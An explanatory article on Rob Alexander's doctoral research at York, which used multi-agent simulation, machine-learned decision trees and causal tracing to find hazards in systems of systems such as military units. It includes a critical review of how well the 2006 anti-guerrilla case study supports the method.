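# Rob Alexander's doctoral research on simulation-based hazard analysis of systems of systems

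## What problem did the thesis set out to solve?

In his PhD thesis at the University of York, *Using Simulation for Systems of Systems Hazard Analysis* (September 2007), computer scientist Rob Alexander proposed simulating large networked systems, such as military units and air traffic control, to find dangerous interactions that engineers would struggle to foresee. He developed the ideas in a series of papers with Tim Kelly, a York specialist in safety arguments, and later became a senior lecturer (associate professor) in the same department.

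Alexander's thesis is about hazard analysis, the search for dangerous states that a new system might get into. This is an early step in safety engineering, which deals with systems whose malfunction can kill. Engineers have serviceable methods for cars and chemical plants, but Alexander wanted one for something more like a whole military force, whose aircraft, guns, vehicles and people keep moving and regrouping.

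### Hazards and the argument for safety

The basic concept of the field is the hazard. The UK Ministry of Defence's safety standard Def Stan 00-56 defines it as any condition of a system, physical or not, that could lead to an accident. An earlier event often causes that condition. *Engineering Safety-Critical Complex Systems* (Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly, 2008) gives the example of a car that loses steering control. On an empty airfield the car may roll harmlessly to a stop, but on a motorway it may swerve into the next lane and hit another vehicle. The accident is the harmful event itself, in this case the collision, and one hazard can lead to several different accidents.

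Engineers draw the boundaries between hazards partly for convenience. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly describe hazards as a view that engineers impose on a system to manage the huge number of possible accidents and causes. In *Is the "System of Systems" a Useful Concept for Hazard Analysis?*, Rae and Alexander (2011) went further, writing that "hazard" has no universally agreed definition and that no deterministic method exists for finding a system's set of hazards.

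Risk combines the probability of a hazard with the severity of its consequences, which engineers often express as an expected loss of life. A system's risk is the combined risk of all its hazards. In process plants and aviation, a common baseline is that all hazards combined should cause a fatality no more than once in a million years, though the figure varies widely. Such rarity makes hazards hard to find. A hazard that is always present soon becomes obvious, so safety engineers worry mostly about those that appear rarely, or often but only in particular circumstances.

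A developer who wants a regulator's approval may have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, described how European regulation had moved from mainly requiring compliance with prescriptive codes to requiring developers and operators to argue for the safety of their own systems. In perhaps the simplest safety case, the developer claims to have identified every hazard and dealt with each one adequately, and then argues that the total remaining risk is acceptable.

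The claim to have identified every hazard is awkward because it concerns the unknown. If the list omits a hazard, or one cause of a known hazard, the estimate of total risk could be very wrong. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly add that a developer cannot justify the claim by citing the effort put into the search. For an extremely complicated system that relies on poorly understood technology, a convincing claim of completeness may be impossible, and the developer may have to change the design until analysis becomes possible.

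### Tracing a failure by hand

Engineers often begin looking for hazards by brainstorming, which brings together safety specialists and people who know the domain. They then use more systematic techniques, such as functional failure analysis (FFA). In FFA, engineers list the system's functions and ask what would happen if the system did not perform each one, performed it at the wrong time or performed it incorrectly. For example, if a car's brakes were applied at the wrong time, the car could stop suddenly on a clear motorway.

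HAZOP (hazard and operability study) is a technique used in the chemical industry. A team works through a diagram of a plant and applies a fixed list of guide words, such as "no", "more" or "reverse", to each pipe and vessel to suggest how it could go wrong. For example, applying "more" to the temperature of a tank leads the team to ask what could heat the contents past their flash point. The team then works backwards to possible causes and forwards to consequences.

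The forward step depends on the analyst's ability to follow an effect through the system. In *System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning*, Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly (2006) observed that even in ordinary safety-critical systems, the sequences that lead from failure to accident can be many and complex. But a single vehicle or chemical plant has a well-defined boundary, so an analyst can list the components inside it, suppose that one fails, and follow the effect from part to part to see whether it ends in a hazard. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly note that most techniques, including FFA and HAZOP, deal with one failure at a time to keep the analysis tractable. Analysts rarely consider failures that coincide.

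These methods were already under strain before anyone applied them to networks of vehicles. In an earlier York thesis on safety-critical computing, Pumfrey (1999) warned that rising expectations of functionality and performance were challenging the available design and assessment processes, and that the limits of the analysis techniques in particular were becoming obvious.

### Systems of systems

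A system of systems is a set of distributed, differing and partly autonomous systems that work together. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly concede that the term is somewhat controversial, but they give air traffic control and network-centric warfare as undisputed examples. In network-centric warfare, military units share information over a data network and act on it together. The components in both examples are mobile, operate over whole regions or even continents, and frequently interact ad hoc.

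An analyst of a system of systems loses most of what made hand tracing possible. The system's boundary moves, so the list of components goes out of date when an aircraft enters a controlled region or a unit receives a new air-defence system. Designers of a plant can limit the interactions between its parts, but this may do little when the parts are moving vehicles and aircraft. Military designers may even want units to form ad hoc groups because they perform better that way. Wrong information can spread by many unpredictable routes. Several manufacturers build the components at different times and several organisations operate them, so the designer of any one component may never have a clear picture of the whole. Because these systems are new, there are also few past examples to learn from.

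Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly illustrate the difficulty by asking what happens to a civilian car when the crew or software of a military unit's reconnaissance aircraft mistakes it for an enemy tank.

Whether the mistaken report endangers the car depends on the other units and the procedures in force, so nobody can tell by studying the aircraft alone. It matters whether any other unit has a weapon that can reach the car, and whether any has sensors good enough to correct the report. If the rules allow gunners to fire on a single report, the car is in danger at once. If they require a second sighting, timing matters, because another aircraft whose patrol crosses the road in two minutes may correct the mistake, while one that crossed it two minutes ago will not.

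The three authors also include the state of mind of the people involved among the factors: whether they are relaxed or on edge, whether they expect the enemy or think there is a ceasefire, and whether they want to see the enemy. A nervous crew sent to check the report might well take a blurred shape for the tank they had heard about.

The same misidentification can therefore end in a corrected mark on a map or in the deaths of the people in the car, and which outcome follows does not depend on the aircraft. An analyst using FFA would probably identify the error, since "reports the wrong kind of target" is an obvious way for a reconnaissance function to fail. But to find its consequences, the analyst would have to repeat the tracing for each arrangement of units, each set of procedures and each moment at which the error might occur.

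Alexander and his co-authors define a system-of-systems hazard as a condition of the overall system's configuration, "physical or otherwise, that can lead to an accident". The words "or otherwise" cover cases such as a false entry in a shared picture of the battlefield, which is dangerous even though nothing physical has changed. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly exclude hazards that stay within one entity, such as an engine failure that brings down an aircraft, because current techniques handle these relatively well.

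They make the same distinction at a much smaller scale in another example, a proposed treatment in which doctors would inject artificial platelets to speed up clotting. A platelet that strayed into the wrong tissue could perhaps detect this and destroy itself. But a single platelet could not detect that the platelets had together formed an oversized clot, because that requires information about many platelets at once. An engineer would find it much easier to argue that the design handles stray platelets than that it handles oversized clots.

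### Accidents in which nothing fails

Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly also raise the possibility that, in certain states of the system, normal behaviour by every entity could be enough to cause an accident, without any error like the aircraft's. A hazard that arises from the interaction of components, possibly without any of them failing, is called an emergent hazard.

Alexander, Herbert and Kelly (2009) give an example from road traffic in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*. A car alone on a road can safely keep to either side or follow the centreline. Two such cars travelling in opposite directions may meet head-on, though neither has a fault and each driver's behaviour would be harmless alone. The UK Highway Code keeps traffic as a whole safe by requiring everybody to drive on the left, even though this forbids behaviour that might be perfectly safe on its own. The Rules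 of the Air do the same for aircraft.

A military unit has many more entities than two cars on a road, so its dangerous combinations are harder to picture. One might require a helicopter to cross a particular field just as a gun crew, following correct orders, opens fire on it. The number of possible states is enormous, which makes the dangerous ones, and the paths that lead to them, difficult to discover. An analyst who starts by supposing that a component has failed has no starting point in a case like this, because no component needs to fail.

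Alexander built on earlier ideas about accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that any complex, tightly coupled system has the potential for catastrophe when minor failures coincide. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, noted that many accidents have several necessary causes. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly infer from her point that someone who had investigated any one of those causes beforehand would not have found the accident plausible. They also extend Perrow's reasoning to actions by two entities that are each safe alone but hazardous in combination. They accept that conventional systems have the same problems, but say that the characteristics of a system of systems make these problems worse.

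### From testing rules to searching for hazards

The research began in the HIRTS DARP, a defence and aerospace research partnership in high-integrity real-time systems. The York researchers were responding to a trend among military forces and air traffic authorities, who were joining their systems into ever larger networks. Unmanned aircraft made the work more urgent because they would add new kinds of autonomous components to systems that governments were already buying.

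Alexander's list of publications shows how the question changed. He presented the first paper, *Characterisation of Systems of Systems Failures*, with Martin Hall-May and Kelly in August 2004. It was an attempt to describe the problem. The definition of a system-of-systems hazard comes from this paper, as does a warning that many failures that look independent have common causes in systems of this type. The warning matters to anyone who multiplies failure probabilities. If two radio links each fail on one mission in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both will fail on one mission in a million. If the usual cause is jamming that cuts both links, the figure is closer to one in a thousand.

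In July 2005 the same three researchers and a fourth, Despotou, turned to prevention in a workshop paper, *Towards Using Simulation to Evaluate Safety Policy for Systems of Systems*. A safety policy is a set of rules that every entity in the system must obey, much as the Highway Code binds every driver. It is hard to tell by inspection whether such a policy will work, because its effect depends on how all the entities behave together. The paper therefore proposed breaking the policy's broad goals down into rules that a machine can interpret, programming simulated entities to obey them, and evaluating the safety of the resulting system.

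That kind of test requires some idea of what the rules are for. An engineer can check whether a separation rule keeps aircraft apart because the danger of collision is already known. If nobody has thought of a dangerous combination, there is no rule to test. By 2006 Alexander was using simulation to look for the hazards themselves. He and his colleagues ran the simulated system with various things going wrong, recorded the accidents, and worked back to the conditions that had produced them. Hall-May and Kelly continued to work on policy, and in September 2006 they presented a paper on it at the same conference where Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly described their search for hazards. Alexander's approach still included policy, as part of any realistic model of how the entities behave.

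The simulations were agent-based (Alexander usually writes "multi-agent"), meaning that each vehicle, person or unit is modelled as a program that perceives, decides and acts. Military modellers had turned to this technique when high-level mathematical models were too abstract to represent the behaviour of individual entities, and Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly saw their own situation as comparable. An analyst can examine both the overall outcome of such a simulation and the individual interactions behind it. This is useful when it is difficult to know in advance which of a system's many features matter for safety, a difficulty the three describe in their abstract.

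The research aimed to find and explain hazards in systems of systems. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly state that they did not attempt confirmatory analysis, which would help to show that a finished system is safe enough. Other researchers were using simulation for something closer to that. Blom and colleagues, for example, ran Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a scenario many times with random variation, to obtain statistical measures of safety in air traffic operations. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly instead sought a qualitative understanding of which conditions lead to which accidents. They treated any hazard the simulation revealed as a hypothesis that engineers would then have to check by more conventional means.

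## How does the method get from a model to an explained hazard?

Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly summarised the simulation method in 2008, a year after Alexander finished his thesis. An earlier version, which Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly published in 2006, differs in a few details that affect the results.

### Choosing what to model

The safety team starts from a source model, a description of the system that its designers have already written. For a British military system, this could be a set of diagrams in MODAF, the Ministry of Defence's notation for describing how its forces, equipment and information fit together. The York researchers worked from partial MODAF models, so engineers had to fill in a good deal.

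The team then lists the safety concerns that the simulation has to represent, such as collisions between aircraft. If nobody programs collisions into the simulation, two aircraft can fly through each other and the log will show nothing unusual. A concern can also be a possible cause, such as a particular equipment failure. Errors creep in when people turn a paper model into a program, so the team writes each concern in terms of the source model and checks it again at every later stage. The concerns give the team some causes and some accidents, and the team uses the rest of the process to find the paths between them.

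The team also picks vignettes, the short operational scenarios in which the simulated system will run. Each vignette specifies the terrain, any hostile forces, and the simulated units' orders and objectives. A poor choice of vignettes can hide a hazard however well the team models the vehicles. For example, a simulated patrol over empty desert will never show what happens to a civilian car.

A model that planners built to predict a unit's performance may not suit hazard analysis, because it can concentrate on what the unit achieves overall. Hazard analysis needs the details of who sends what to whom and what the receiver does with it. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly give two reasons. First, analysts will disturb the system in ways its designers did not expect, and the model has to respond sensibly. Second, analysts work out what could go wrong by studying how the system operates, so they cannot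 use any mechanism that the model leaves out. Alexander and his colleagues consider the interactions between agents more important than the inner workings of each agent, which engineers will usually understand already.

### Deriving the deviations

A deviation is a departure from an agent's intended behaviour, such as a lost radio link. Some deviations come directly from the list of concerns, and the team finds others with guide words, much as a HAZOP team does for a chemical plant.

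In the 2006 version, the analysts first identified the channels through which entities can affect each other. A channel could be a network cable or a radio transmission. It could also be shared airspace, since two aircraft that exchange no messages can still collide. The analysts then applied seven guide words to each channel. They took the words from HAZOP and from SHARD, a York adaptation of HAZOP for computer systems, which Pumfrey described in his thesis. The last column of the table shows each word applied to an invented case in which a drone radios a target's position to a gun crew.

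| Guide word | Meaning | Drone reporting to a gun crew |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The interaction does not occur | The report never arrives |
| Commission | It occurs when not expected | The drone reports a target where there is none |
| Early | It occurs too early | The drone reports before it has confirmed the sighting |
| Late | It occurs too late | The report arrives after the target has moved |
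| Too much | A parameter is too high | The reported distance is too long |
| Too little | A parameter is too low | The reported distance is too short |
| Conflicting | It conflicts with another interaction on the channel | Two drones give different positions for one target |

One entity showing one kind of failure on one channel counts as one deviation.

In the later version, the team applies five guide words to a six-part breakdown of a generic agent. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly do not list the words or the parts in their summary. Applying each word to each part gives thirty prompts for each type of agent, though some will not suggest a believable fault. The same prompts apply to a helicopter, a radar station or an infantry section because the breakdown is generic.

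### Building the agents

To design the agents, the researchers adapted Prometheus, a process for developing agent software by Lin Padgham and Michael Winikoff. Developers first describe the conversations between agents as high-level protocols, then design each agent in detail. A companion program, the Prometheus Design Tool, checks that each agent has the message types it needs to take part in its protocols.

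The tool cannot verify that an agent sends its messages only in the order the protocol allows. For example, a gun crew might have to request clearance, wait for the reply and then fire. The tool would detect that the programmer had forgotten to define the clearance message, but not that the simulated crew had fired without waiting for it. The simulation might then produce an accident that the real procedure would prevent.

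Prometheus also does not provide refinement in the computer science sense, where each more detailed version of a design provably preserves the properties of the previous one. Engineers had to use considerable judgement to get from the source model to the finished agents. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly valued the process mainly for its structure and its cross-checks between stages.

### Which combinations to run

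The team now runs each vignette with different combinations of deviations switched on. Ideally it would run every combination, to reveal every behaviour that the deviations can produce in the model. But each additional deviation doubles the number of combinations, so this is impossible for anything larger than a toy model. The doubling also discourages fine distinctions, because in both versions of the method a deviation is either present in a run or absent. To compare a radio failing at the start with one failing ten minutes later, the team would have to define two deviations.

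The researchers therefore gave each deviation a probability of occurring in a run. The simulation engine multiplies these to get the probability of each combination, and it runs only those above a threshold. The researchers borrowed the threshold from the nuclear industry, where analysts stop studying a dangerous situation once it seems too improbable to be credible. A 2004 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency puts this "incredibility of failure" at 10⁻⁷ per year of operation (once in ten million years), or about 10⁻¹¹ per hour.

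An invented one-hour vignette with 20 independent deviations, each with a probability of 10⁻⁴, illustrates how much work the rule saves.

| Deviations at once | Combinations | Probability of each | Probability of all together | Simulated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.998 | 0.998 | Yes |
| One | 20 | about 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻³ | Yes |
| Two | 190 | about 10⁻⁸ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| Three | 1,140 | about 10⁻¹² | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | No |
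| Four or more | 1,047,225 | 10⁻¹⁶ or less | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | No |

The engine performs 211 runs instead of 1,048,576. At one minute per run, that would take three and a half hours instead of two years.

The rule's weakness is that it tests each combination separately. Any one set of three deviations has a probability of 10⁻¹², a tenth of the threshold below which the engine ignores a combination. But there are 1,140 such sets, and the chance that one of them will occur is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, more than 100 times the threshold. Most may be harmless, but if only a dozen led to accidents, the combined probability of those accidents would exceed the threshold. The problem grows with the size of the model, since 100 deviations of the same probability would form 161,700 sets of three, with a combined probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷.

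Multiplying probabilities is also valid only if the deviations are independent, which they aren't when they share a cause, like the jamming that cuts two radio links. If a shared software fault disabled the sensors of three drones on one mission in a million, the engine would still estimate the probability of the triple failure at 10⁻¹² and skip it. A team could add the shared fault to the model as a separate deviation, but only if somebody had already identified it.

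Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly acknowledged this second difficulty in 2006. They called their approach "somewhat naïve" because it assumed that failures were completely independent, and noted that one failure inside an entity may cause another or reduce its effects. They had also given every failure the same probability, 10⁻³, and wrote that probabilities from a safety analysis of each entity would be much easier to justify.

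In that earlier version, they applied the threshold later. They ran the smaller combinations first, learned rules from the results, and then discarded any rule whose conditions were too improbable. An analyst could still look at a discarded rule and object. When the engine uses the threshold to choose the runs, the skipped combinations produce no results for an analyst to review.

Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly describe probability as a heuristic for directing effort towards the circumstances most likely to occur in practice. It serves reasonably well for that, but it would be a poor basis for claiming that the skipped combinations together pose a negligible risk.

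### Learning rules from the runs

Every run produces a log of what each component did and what state it was in. Accidents are fairly easy to find in these logs because only a few kinds are possible, but their causes are harder to find, so the researchers used machine learning. The learning program takes a table with one row per run, showing which deviations were present and whether a particular accident occurred. From this it produces a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests that classifies a run as "accident" or "safe".

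Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly chose C4.5, a decision-tree algorithm by Ross Quinlan, in a version called J48 from the free data-mining package WEKA. They wanted engineers to be able to read the tree, and never intended to use it to predict the outcome of new runs. They ruled out conventional neural networks and Bayesian learners because people cannot easily inspect what such models have learned. C4.5 was also fast and reliable, and its trees were easy to turn into rules.

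A toy case with three deviations, A, B and C, shows how such an algorithm works. There are eight possible combinations, and each is run once. Suppose the accident happens only in the two runs where A and B are both present, one with C and one without.

The algorithm looks for the test that best separates accidents from safe runs. It measures how mixed a group of runs is by its entropy. If a fraction *p* of the runs end in an accident, the entropy is

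−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

This is 0 bits when all the runs have the same outcome and 1 bit when they divide evenly. For the full set *p* is 0.25, which gives 0.811 bits.

Splitting the runs on A produces two groups of four. The runs without A are all safe, so their entropy is 0. Two of the four runs with A end in an accident, so their entropy is 1. The average is 0.5, which is 0.311 bits lower than the entropy before the split. This reduction is the information gain. Splitting on B gives the same gain. Splitting on C gives none, because one run in four ends in an accident whether C is present or not.

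The algorithm picks A or B, since they tie. If it picks A, it next examines the four runs in which A is present, and a test for B perfectly separates the accidents from the safe runs. An engineer can read the finished tree as a rule that the accident occurs if and only if A and B are both present. C does not appear in the tree.

C4.5 normally ranks splits by the gain ratio, which is the information gain divided by a measure of how finely the split divides the data. In the toy case every split makes two equal groups, so the divisor is 1 bit and the figures do not change. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly do not specify whether they used the information gain or the gain ratio.

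They grew a separate tree for each possible accident. For each tree, they first removed the runs that contained only other accidents, so that the program compared the chosen accident with safe runs alone. The resulting tree may therefore misclassify a combination that leads to a different accident, because the program was given no such runs.

The probability threshold can also leave the program with too few examples. In the earlier example, an accident that requires both A and B would occur in only one of the 211 runs. At its default settings, J48 will not make a split that isolates a single run, so it would produce a tree that labels every run safe and is correct for 210 of them. An analyst would have to find the accident in the list of outcomes. If each deviation were ten times as likely, sets of three would pass the threshold and the same accident could occur in 19 runs, enough for the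 program to find the pattern.

### Finding the hazard between cause and accident

Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly give an example of a learned rule: if aircraft 1 loses radio communication, it collides with aircraft 2. They call such rules "high-level descriptions of hazards", but by their own definition this rule omits the hazard. It contains only a cause, the loss of radio communication, and an accident, the collision. The hazard is a situation between the two, such as the aircraft being on crossing paths at the same height while the controller believes that one has turned away.

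Engineers have to identify that condition for themselves, and the choice of remedy depends on it. If they looked only at the rule, they might fit a second radio to aircraft 1. But a misheard instruction could put the two aircraft in the same position even if every radio worked. Requiring the aircraft to fly at different heights would deal with both causes.

Someone has to examine individual runs to find what happened between cause and accident. In the 2006 work, the researchers watched replays of runs that matched a rule, so they knew what outcome to expect. But an observer can easily miss a cause that occurs long before its effect. The later version of the method therefore adds causal tracing, using a technique that D. N. Lam and K. S. Barber published in *Comprehending Agent Software* (2005).

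An analyst gives Lam and Barber's tool the log of one run and picks an event to explain. The tool searches the log for the event's immediate causes, then for their causes, and so on until it reaches the starting conditions or something from outside the simulated agents. The result is a graph of causes leading to the chosen event.

Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly illustrate this with a drone that attacks an enemy unit with a laser-guided bomb. Working backwards, the tool finds that the attack was part of an "air strike" plan. The drone selected that plan because it had the goal of destroying the enemy unit, and it formed that goal because it received information about the unit's location.

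If the "enemy unit" were really a civilian car, the analyst would want to trace the causes further back, perhaps to a report from a reconnaissance aircraft and then to a faulty sensor. The hazardous condition would appear partway along this chain, where the units' shared information contains a false target and an armed drone is in range.

The tool finds these links using what Lam and Barber call background knowledge, a stored set of ways one type of event can cause another. One entry might be that receiving a target's location can lead an agent to form a goal. The tool cannot find a kind of cause that nobody has entered, so the graph will stop short or leave out a branch.

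### Deciding what to change

The analysts then have to decide whether the accident could happen in reality. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly suggest that the analysts first ask why the algorithm learned a rule, and whether it reflects the real system or a quirk of the simulation. They remove rules that correspond to nothing real. They attach an explanation to each remaining rule, with references to runs that show the behaviour clearly. After that, they consider whether the hazard is serious and plausible enough to act on.

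The analysts make that decision with the rest of the safety team and other interested parties, and they can respond at several levels. For the civilian car, they could change the configuration by adding a second reconnaissance aircraft, the design by giving the first aircraft a better sensor, or the policy by forbidding any unit to attack on a single report. Any of these changes produces a different system, which may have new hazards, so the team revises the model and repeats the analysis.

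### Why the researchers did not use model checking

Model checking is another way to search a model for dangerous states. A program systematically explores the states that a formal model can reach and tests whether any violates a stated requirement. If the search is exhaustive and finds no violation, the requirement holds throughout the model. The York method cannot give that assurance because it examines only the runs that the engine selects.

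Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly preferred simulation, combined with learning and tracing, because engineers can use it with almost any kind of multi-agent model. An agent's state can consist of a few distinct modes or of continuous quantities such as speed and fuel, and its behaviour can be controlled by a written script or a neural network. The learning program needs only the list of deviations and the outcome of each run, regardless of how the agents work inside.

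This is a sensible reason for systems that mix aircraft, software and people, though it does not rule out using both techniques. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined them to look for situations where an aircraft's automation would surprise its pilots. Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems*, also proposed a two-layer hazard analysis, with one layer using formal supervisory control theory and the other using simulation.

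## What did the case studies find, and how far can the results be trusted?

Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly tried the 2006 version of the method on a simulated military unit fighting guerrillas, and published enough figures for readers to check parts of the analysis. Alexander's 2007 thesis had two case studies, which the 2008 account mentions only briefly.

### A unit fighting guerrillas

The unit consisted of drones, unmanned self-propelled guns and transport helicopters carrying infantry. The infantry moved only by air, so the researchers modelled each helicopter and its troops as one agent. They wrote a single vignette, in which the unit had to find and defeat several stationary enemy positions. The drones flew fixed search paths and added what they found to a picture of the battlefield that every friendly unit could see. The guns fired at each enemy position until the drones reported that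 it was weak enough, and then the helicopters flew in to take the ground. The main danger came then, because the helicopters had people on board.

The researchers defined 18 deviations, each a single failure in one vehicle, such as drone 4 losing its communications. Each deviation could be on or off, and they ran this small model with all 262,144 combinations. They studied the results by hand and found three hazards. They also listed the types of accident that could happen.

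They then tested whether the learning program could produce rules that covered the same three hazards from only 8,000 runs, about 3% of the total. They did this because a larger model would have too many combinations to run them all.

| Possible accident | Hazard found by hand | Occurrences in the 8,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two helicopters collide | None | None |
| A helicopter and a drone collide | None | None |
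| A friendly gun hits a landed helicopter | Friendly forces are in the field of fire of inaccurate artillery | 14 runs for each of two helicopters |
| Two drones collide | A drone in shared airspace cannot detect other aircraft | 2,048 runs for one pair, 3,904 for another |
| Enemy fire hits a helicopter | A helicopter comes within range of a strong enemy unit | 6,657 to 6,966 runs for each of four helicopters |

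The program learned at least one rule for each type of accident that occurred. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly concluded that the example supported their hypothesis.

### Why a gun fired on a helicopter

Some of the rules are unsurprising. For example, drone 1 collides with drone 4 if drone 4 can no longer sense other aircraft. An analyst using FFA would probably have found that.

The rule for a gun hitting helicopter 1 requires drone 4 to have lost its communications while drone 2 still has them, and gun 3 to be able to hit the area it aims at. When the researchers watched replays, they saw that without drone 4's reports the unit found the enemy positions in a different order. This changed both the order in which the guns fired at the positions and the order in which the helicopters flew to them, so a helicopter could come under fire from its own side. If drone 2 lost its communications too,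 the order changed again and the accident did not happen, which few analysts would guess.

The researchers asked whether this was a quirk of the simulation, since it seemed to need a helicopter in exactly the wrong place at the wrong moment. They decided it was less of a coincidence than it looked, because the guns and the helicopters both head for the enemy positions soon after the drones reveal them. Drone 4 mattered so much because its flight path covered many of those positions. The researchers suggested spreading the coverage more evenly, perhaps with an additional drone, but they do not report rerunning the simulation with that change.

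This result is the study's best evidence for simulation. Any team would list the loss of a radio link as a possible failure, but it would be hard to trace by hand how a silent drone leads to a shell landing on a helicopter. The result is weaker evidence for searching through combinations of failures, because the rule needs only one failure.

The rule also does not fit the list of hazards well. The researchers matched this accident to the hazard of inaccurate artillery, but in the most probable version of the rule the gun fires accurately. The learning program may have found a hazard that the manual study described too narrowly. That would have been a better result than the one the researchers claimed, but they do not discuss it.

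### How good were the rules?

Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly report accuracies of 96.7% to 100% for their decision trees. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the program compared each accident only with safe runs, and just 192 of the 8,000 runs were safe.

For enemy fire hitting helicopter 1, the program had 6,657 runs with the accident and 192 without. Predicting an accident every time would be right for 97.2% of these runs, slightly more than the 96.7% accuracy reported for the learned tree, which has 54 rules.

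The rule for gun 3 and helicopter 1 has a different problem. It correctly classifies 99.5% of the 206 runs that the program used, but it places no conditions on the other 14 deviations, so its conditions must have held in at least several hundred of the 8,000 runs. The accident happened in only 14 runs. In nearly all the others, a different accident occurred, and the researchers had removed those runs before training.

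It is also unclear which runs the program used. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly wrote that most of the 8,000 runs contained only a few failures. But their rule for the collision between drones 4 and 3 depends on a single failure, so that failure must have been present in all 3,904 runs where the collision occurred. If the researchers had started with the smallest combinations of failures and worked up, any single failure could have appeared in at most 3,214 runs.

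The figures would fit better if the researchers had counted through the combinations in binary and stopped at 8,000. That count would use only 13 of the 18 deviations, and each of the last five of those 13 would be switched on in exactly 3,904 runs. If the researchers did select the runs this way, the other five deviations never appeared in the training data, and a typical run had six or seven failures at once. That might explain why so few runs were safe. Most of the runs would also have represented situations too improbable to matter by the researchers' own threshold, which rules out any combination of four or more failures at their assumed failure rate.

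The researchers had already run the 254,144 combinations that the program never used, which gave them a good way to test the rules. But they reported accuracy only on the training data, and wrote that further testing would have to establish whether a rule was the best inference.

### What the comparison leaves out

In the 2006 study, the researchers compared the learned rules with a list of hazards they had found in the same simulation. This comparison can show that a small part of the results is enough to recover something already known about the model. No HAZOP team analysed the unit, so the study cannot show that simulation finds hazards such a team would miss. The researchers also did not report asking outside experts to judge the hazards or checking them against the experience of real units.

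The standard for success was also generous. The researchers counted a hazard as covered if they had a rule for causing the corresponding accident, although a rule does not contain the hazardous condition itself. They acknowledged this gap, but thought it plausible that an engineer who studied the rules would discover the hazards rather than merely notice that accidents could happen. They said they would need larger industrial case studies to be more certain.

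Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly describe the two case studies in Alexander's thesis as plausible, one "purely hypothetical" and the other provided by industry. They report that the studies produced "some interesting hazards", but do not name the systems, list the hazards or compare them with the results of another method. They call the results promising and say it is important to replicate them in a real industrial or operational development.

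They also leave it unclear whether the hypothetical case was the anti-guerrilla unit. Even if it was, the 2006 figures might not apply to the thesis, because the method had changed by the time it was written.

Alexander and Kelly presented *Combining Simulation with Machine Learning to Build Accident Models* at a workshop in May 2006, four months before the conference paper with Kazakov. The workshop paper's title alone is no reason to count it as another case study, and the conference paper cites no further results from it. *Safety and Security in Multiagent Systems* (Barley, Mouratidis and colleagues, 2009) collects 22 papers from that series of workshops, including the York group's 2005 paper on safety policy, but not the May 2006 paper.

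### Is one new hazard enough?

Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly argue that the method is useful if it finds one hazard that engineers did not find by other means, even if several of its other suggestions turn out to be unrealistic. It can also miss some hazards and still be useful, because it is not meant to show that a system is safe. They accept that investigating false hazards could become so expensive that the method would be impractical.

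This is a reasonable standard for a search tool, since a single overlooked hazard can kill people. But applying it requires knowing what the other means would have found, because a competent HAZOP team might have quickly identified the same "interesting" hazards. Neither the 2006 paper nor the 2008 account reports such a comparison, so the case studies do not establish that the method met even this standard.

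A method can be useful in this sense and still be a poor choice. Suppose a team spends 200 days building and running a simulation, and finds one new hazard along with 30 false ones. If a HAZOP team could have found four new hazards in the same time, the developer should have chosen the HAZOP. To judge this, a safety manager would need to know how long the analysis took and how many of the suggested hazards were false, and the published accounts give neither figure.

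A better test would give two teams of similar experience the same system description and budget. One team would use simulation and the other conventional techniques. Outside experts would then judge all the hazards without knowing which team had proposed them. This would show what the simulation added and how much it cost, but not whether either list of hazards was complete.

Alexander later made similar criticisms of his whole field. Rae, Nicholson and Alexander (2010), in *The state of practice in system safety research evaluation*, classified two years of papers from a system safety conference. They found a small group of observational papers with strong evaluation and a large body that offered guidance nobody had evaluated. Alexander, Rae and Nicholson (2010), in *Matching research goals and methods in system safety engineering*, also described evaluation as a weakness of the field and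 said it had a poor record of applying appropriate research methods.

By this standard the 2006 study is better than many papers, since it stated a hypothesis and reported figures that others could check. But it tested whether a program could recover hazards from a simulation, and an engineer choosing a method needs to know whether it improves the analysis of a real system. *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and colleagues, 2020), which Alexander co-wrote, was still making the complaint, arguing that safety science was stagnating for lack of empirical progress and that researchers should concentrate on describing work instead of prescribing changes to it.

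### What the simulation can miss

Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly considered completeness the biggest concern. They divided it into whether the analysis reveals every hazard in the simulated model and whether the model contains every hazard of the real system.

The anti-guerrilla unit was small enough for the researchers to run every combination, but only for one vignette and 18 failures. Helicopters never collided with each other or with drones in any of the runs. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly limited this finding to the deviations they had implemented, which were all failures inside individual vehicles. They had a guide word for messages that arrive late, but did not include a late message among the 18. With a larger model, the team also has to leave most of the combinations untested.

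More computing time would help with that gap, but it would not reveal a hazard that the model leaves out. The researchers replied in 2006 that almost all hazard analysis relies on a model. A HAZOP team, for example, studies a diagram rather than the plant itself. Real systems are too complex to analyse directly, and engineers need to look for hazards before anyone has settled the details of the design.

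This is a fair answer to anyone who rejects simulation outright, but Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly noticed that people who work from a diagram can interpret it sensibly and make up for its deficiencies. A chemical engineer may remember that a certain valve tends to stick even if the diagram doesn't show it, whereas a simulated valve will stick only if somebody has programmed it to.

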